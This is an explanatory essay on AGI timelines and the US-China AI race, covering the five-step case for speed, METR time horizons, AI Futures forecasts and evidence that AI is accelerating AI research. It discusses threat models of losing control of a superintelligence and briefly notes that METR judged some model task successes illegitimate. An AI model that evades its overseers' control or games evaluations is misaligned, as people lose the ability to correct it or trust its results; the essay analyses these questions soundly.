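# Is artificial general intelligence near, and does a race between the United States and China favour speed over safety?

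## The argument that the United States must move fast, step by step

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Several American companies have made building it their main purpose, and experts disagree about how soon they will succeed. Many officials, legislators and executives in Washington believe that the United States has to build AGI before China does, and therefore must not slow down for safety. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, versions of this belief motivated the Biden administration's decision to cut China off from advanced chips and have since been used by the Trump administration to justify removing rules on American companies.

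Definitions of AGI vary, so people who give different dates for its arrival may have different systems in mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* sets a higher standard, requiring systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of that definition are inconsistent, because matching people is easier than surpassing the best of them at everything. The second part comes close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The former White House official R. David Edelman, speaking on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China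 really in an AI "race"?* (2026), thinks one can argue that a form of AGI already exists, and adds that nobody will be notified on the day it arrives.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs such models, and it accounts for most of the spending. On the same podcast, the China specialist Kyle Chan mentioned estimates of a trillion dollars or more for new American data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027. In this debate, safety work mostly means that, before releasing a frontier model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, secures it against theft and misuse, and corrects the faults it finds. This takes time because some faults appear only under long and varied testing, and a corrected model must be tested again.

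### The five claims

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to build it gains lasting power over the others.
3. China is close behind and is trying to get there first.
4. Time spent on safety costs a meaningful part of the American lead.
5. So speed should come before precaution.

Different advocates argue for different steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the first two in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. According to Lawfare's summary, he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and defined it as AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

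*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this outlook the dominance doctrine. It holds that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress then compounds, so whoever reaches that point first, even by a little, pulls steadily further ahead. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons and defences, until it can neutralise any opponent with few resources and little risk to itself. This position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, or simply a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up.

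Advocates support the claim about China partly by assertion and partly by appeal to prudence. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quotes the commissioner Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Michael Kuiken, another member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that he had urged colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it had moved ahead. The possibility of surprise is a sensible reason to prepare, but it is not evidence of what China is doing.

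The claim that safety measures slow American developers comes up most often in arguments against regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several examples to rebut them. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development over safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the People's Republic of China). Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Neither estimated the delay, and an estimate would help. Asked how far ahead the American labs are, Edelman said three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. An extra month of testing would use up a third of a three-month lead but only about a twentieth of an eighteen-month one. The loss might be smaller, because a developer can train its next model while testing holds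 up the release of a finished one.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, has stated the conclusion most bluntly, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Even if the first four claims in the numbered list are true, moving fast is the better choice only if coming second would be worse than building a powerful system that people cannot correct or stop. When Axios asked Kuiken about this loss of control, Kuiken granted that there were risks along the way and said it was better for the American government to have the capability than the Chinese one. That answer matters only if somebody can control AGI, and Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine takes for granted that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it.

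Aschenbrenner's better answer is that both sides in a neck-and-neck race would be "forced to throw any caution by the wayside", so only a comfortable lead gives anyone room for error. On this view, moving fast now lets the leader be more careful later. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the leader actually slowing down while a rival is still trying to catch up, with no agreed sign of when to do so.

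### Where people get off

The conclusion depends on every step. If AGI is decades away, a few months of testing today will not decide who builds it. If being first brings no lasting power, coming second is a setback a country can recover from. If China is far behind, or is pursuing a different goal, the United States does not need to rush. And if safety work takes little time, the United States does not have to choose between safety and speed.

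This chain of claims is also weaker than it feels. If someone gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴). An advocate of moving fast can fairly reply that a 41% chance of permanent subordination would justify great haste. But someone who sees a modest chance of losing control of AI altogether, and worries that haste raises it, can use the same reasoning to argue for caution.

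One can expect AGI soon and still reject the race. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents largely share the dominance doctrine's view of how fast AI will advance, but disagree that a superintelligence could be controlled. If nobody can control it, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues expect AGI within decades and perhaps much sooner, and argue that racing towards it exposes the United States to being overtaken, to war and to loss of control. The writer Dan Wang, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, says he is not sceptical about AI itself, but he doubts the decisive advantage because Chinese labs would probably follow any American breakthrough closely.

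The opposite combination, doubting that AGI is near but still wanting to win the race, is just as common, including in the Trump administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted to win the race, and defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". According to Transformer, denying China chips makes sense if the goal is to reach AGI first, but selling China American chips may count as winning if the goal is market share.

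Some reasons for moving fast do not depend on beating anyone. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and that faster development could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument does not require China to be pursuing AGI, but it fails if the danger comes mainly from AGI itself.

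### Three meanings of "race"

Much of the confusion comes from the word itself, which covers at least three different situations.

The mildest kind of race is a rivalry for markets. Companies and countries compete to sell models, chips and cloud services, and the runner-up still has customers. This race goes on within the United States as much as between the United States and China. Chan describes American labs racing one another to AGI, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a contest between a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can capture this market for good, since users switch between models on price and convenience. They would treat an American lead like a lead in any other industry, as worth having but no reason to stop weighing costs and benefits, as governments do for medicines or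 cars.

In an arms race between states, by contrast, each side builds up military capability because the other does, and the race has no natural end. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, predicted that AI would produce many arms races at once, because the technology is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, and its civilian and military uses overlap. Being ahead matters in such a race because a state that falls behind may suffer for it in a war, but being behind one year does not mean a state will be behind the next.

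The five-step argument is strong only if "race" has the third meaning, a contest with a finish line. The race to the Moon had a finish line. In AI, it could be AGI or superintelligence, but only if the side that gets there first can stop the other from getting there later. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute piece, uses the atomic bomb to show how much the importance of being first depends on circumstances. The Second World War would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made so much difference in the Cold War that followed.

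### How the framing took hold

American worry about an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. He said OpenAI had to keep up and asked for billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

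In a November 2018 review essay, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They also quoted a 2017 forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google's parent company, that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. 2025 has passed with American labs still ahead.

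Warnings about describing AI development as a race appeared almost as soon as people began doing so. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) argued that race rhetoric, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that a Cold War mindset would push militaries to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms-race description got the risks of AI wrong and added new ones, and Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, recommended a practical mix of competition and cooperation. These writers were mostly concerned with markets and weapons, and said little about AGI.

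That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas then spread among policymakers: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Transformer stresses that this story served the interests of the people telling it. Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund soon after publishing the essay, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Such interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't settle whether it is right.

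The idea reached an official document on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, and this was the first of its report's 32 recommendations. It said Congress should give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also said Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that moves defence orders to the front of suppliers' queues. Neither step concerns testing the resulting AGI or keeping it under control. All 12 commissioners voted for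 the report as a whole, most of which deals with other matters.

Kuiken later explained that the Commission meant contracts with industry and had left the design to the executive branch. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole society.

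On 23 July 2025 the White House officially framed AI as a race when it released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation (including the removal of regulatory barriers), infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objected that the government was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The government's own summary of the plan describes the contest more loosely. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, which is a claim about markets, and it promises security benefits as well as economic ones. However, the plan itself also compares the AI race to the space race, which America won by reaching a single goal, landing on the Moon.

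## Projecting the arrival of AGI from measured trends

The claim that AGI is near is easiest to test when it rests on a measured trend. Forecasters pick a quantity that has grown steadily, such as the length of the software tasks AI can complete, and calculate when it will reach a level they associate with AGI. The forecast can fail because the trend changes, or because AI that reaches the chosen level still falls short of AGI.

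### Measuring a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the task is, and the model usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

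To set the lengths, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock. They have about five years' experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, and METR falls back on estimates where it has no reliable ones. A model then attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for each model. A METR (2026) research note on modelling choices gives the formula, which simplifies to

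p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

Most of the values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes the suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the same suite, as cited in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

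| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure |

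Since 2019 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days. METR gets a doubling time of 131 days when it counts only models from 2023 onwards, and 89 days when it counts only those from 2024 onwards. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, puts the latest fit for the period since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. It also gives an 80% horizon of three to four hours for models whose 50% horizon is 16 hours or more.

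In November 2026 METR replaced this picture with one based on harder tasks, including much longer ones and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

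### From hours to dates

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling and 49 months at seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR published the figure for Mythos Preview, AI would reach year-long software tasks in September 2028 or June 2030. At the 89-day rate, it would reach them in early 2028.

The projection depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon in May was only 8 hours, the projection needs one more doubling. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about two doublings, which delays the projected date by eight or nine months at the faster rate.

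The meaning of a 2,000-hour horizon is much less clear. A model that completed half of all well-specified, year-long software projects would be very useful but might still be poor at most other cognitive work. To predict AGI from such a horizon, a forecaster needs a theory of how skill at software leads to skill at other cognitive work.

### The AI Futures model

The most detailed public theory of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves itself until it is superintelligent. The group has since built a mathematical model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised that model in August.

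The model's inputs are the growth of compute and of the human research workforce at the leading companies. From these it calculates the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with software improvements that get more ability out of the same chips. The authors convert effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI derives by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. In August they put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year.

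The model then sets the score at which AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Well before then, AI speeds up coding and therefore software progress, which raises effective compute and leads to more automated coding. Once coding no longer needs people, their main remaining contribution is "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In the model, AI improves at this too, which speeds up the feedback loop. The loop is somewhat slower in the August version, because a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better training methods.

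Each author enters ranges for the uncertain numbers, and the model turns them into a spread of dates. The last milestone is superintelligence. The one before it is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors treat this as AGI, though it is a higher bar than matching capable humans at most tasks.

The weak point of the forecast is the score at which the Automated Coder arrives. Until August the forecasters set it with time horizons, and they now concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. The August update added two other ways to set it. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that the milestone comes at 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five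 months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR experiment whose results METR believed were biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

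The other addition is revenue. So far the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the authors guess how much a company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one person guessed the parameters for all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

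Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median for a slightly stronger coding milestone was 2030. By the end of 2025, Lifland expected the Automated Coder in early 2032, and Kokotajlo expected it in late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's revised suite showed faster growth. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at a four-month doubling time. The August update shortened the timelines only slightly. A much larger revision came in November, after new evidence about how AI is changing AI research.

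### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has disclosed the most about this. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

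Anthropic's fixed tests are more informative. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another experiment, teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

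To test its models' judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, and asked the models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The increase is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but the 64% is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong.

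An outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

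Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The company had also been more guarded in public, where its August report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called a speed-up above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

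The AI Futures Project responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group took 80% of an extra 0.9, or about 0.7, and so estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4%.

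All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their methods place the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, and the early end comes from discarding every model run that does not match the 1.7 figure. With METR's 1.4 in place of 1.9, the same arithmetic would give a speed-up of only about 1.3. The authors could not settle on why their model had been so wrong, which is a reason to treat its new output with care.

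Other results from late 2026 support the same conclusion without depending on redacted data. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with the help of one of two Claude models. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer AI alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also cite preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, on tasks with checkable answers.

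### The weakest points

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error in its time horizons, often shifting them by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take a person eight hours or more, only five had lengths measured by timing people. According to Metavert, when METR reviewed long tasks that models had apparently solved, it judged at least 16% of the successes illegitimate.

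Errors of this kind have only a limited effect on the projected dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months' progress at the faster rate, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

A more damaging criticism would concern the rate of growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them thirty are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after 2023 came from crossing this easier range. But that cannot explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6,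 which was all in the harder range. The time horizon rose from one hour to twelve in a year, doubling every three and a half months.

The trend may still apply to a narrower range of work than it seems to. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR measures the very skills AI companies are training for, so progress on the plot may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* expects the fast pace to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and can no longer grow faster than total compute. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so the exponential shape may reflect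 the choice of scale more than the growth in ability. Forecasters can answer this objection by choosing a milestone that needs no scale, such as whether a company would still want human engineers.

#### Test tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon matches what a new hire with no background knowledge could do in a day, and that models perform much worse when people judge the work as a whole. On the November tasks, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

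In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times those at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, real work is on a slower trend and the delay will keep growing. These estimates call for some caution because the benchmark horizons are themselves projected from ECI scores.

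The forecasters can reply that METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting levels. They can also reply that the AI Futures argument depends on AI automating AI research first, not every job, so poor performance at ordinary office work would delay AGI only if the same weaknesses held back research.

#### Ceilings

A benchmark stops being useful when models can do nearly everything in it. Models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, in two years. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the January suite, and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings. Near a ceiling, forecasters cannot tell from the data whether a trend is speeding up or levelling off. Uplift and revenue have no such ceiling, which is one reason to use them,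 but uplift estimates come largely from the impressions of people who work at AI companies.

#### Whether the speed-up compounds

Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. Research will keep accelerating only if each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This evidence is useful, but it covers only about a year, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

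The need for human judgement could limit how much AI speeds up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic replies that big ideas are rare, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Experiments also need chips, and more AI labour does not immediately supply more of them. Because labour is only one input, Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

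#### Chips and power

The trends also depend on ever more compute. Anthropic lists chip production, power grid expansion and the connections between chips as possible limits, along with a sudden shock to the supply of chips or electricity. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly than before, which they think would slow progress if AI were not taking over more of the research. Their short timelines therefore depend on automation arriving before the compute slowdown has much effect.

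### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

Most other forecasters, by contrast, underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January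 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 was halfway there within weeks.

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the broadest test, a survey on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI published the results for the survey's 421 respondents. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
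|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
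| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents predicted most benchmark results well but were often wrong about AI's consequences, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. Revenue was nearly double what they expected, partly because they started from an outdated figure. It also grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

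Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The two groups disagreed about what high scores would mean for research and the rest of the economy, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts could not resolve that disagreement.

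## Why experts give such different dates for AGI

Published dates for AGI run from 2026 into the twenty-second century. Part of that spread comes from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve and what it still cannot do. The rest comes from people predicting different events, and changing only the wording of the question can move the answer by decades.

### Two questions, seventy years apart

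The largest survey of its kind is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the effect of wording better than anything since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) polled 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked a smaller group of 774 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116.

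An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two forecasts and do not choose between them. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have given the date when machines would actually have replaced people, although the instructions for both questions were to consider only what was feasible.

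The same gap appeared before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers, who expected machines to manage every task in about 45 years but predicted a 50% chance of full automation of labour only within 122 years.

The dates experts give depend even on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the milestone was within each. For machines that can do every task, the answers from people who named years implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the answers from people who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. Their headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates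 of about 2040 and about 2057.

Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia also put the date when machines would master every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

Some of the survey's shorter-range forecasts have already turned out wrong. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. About three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an unreleased Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected this in 2035. When the 2023 respondents named jobs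 that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematics.

### The current spread

The best recent poll of experts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the poll's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

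Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates are later. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065, so their answers imply roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 and an overall chance that passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. The panel was also predicting when more than half its own members would agree that AGI existed, and that agreement would be slow to form.

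The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it was too cautious. The median expert expected models to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026 they expected an 80% time horizon of about three and a half hours, up from an hour and a half when polling began. On 8 May, before polling closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings, or under ten months even at the slower historical rate. An expert who still thinks 2030 is right must expect growth to slow sharply.

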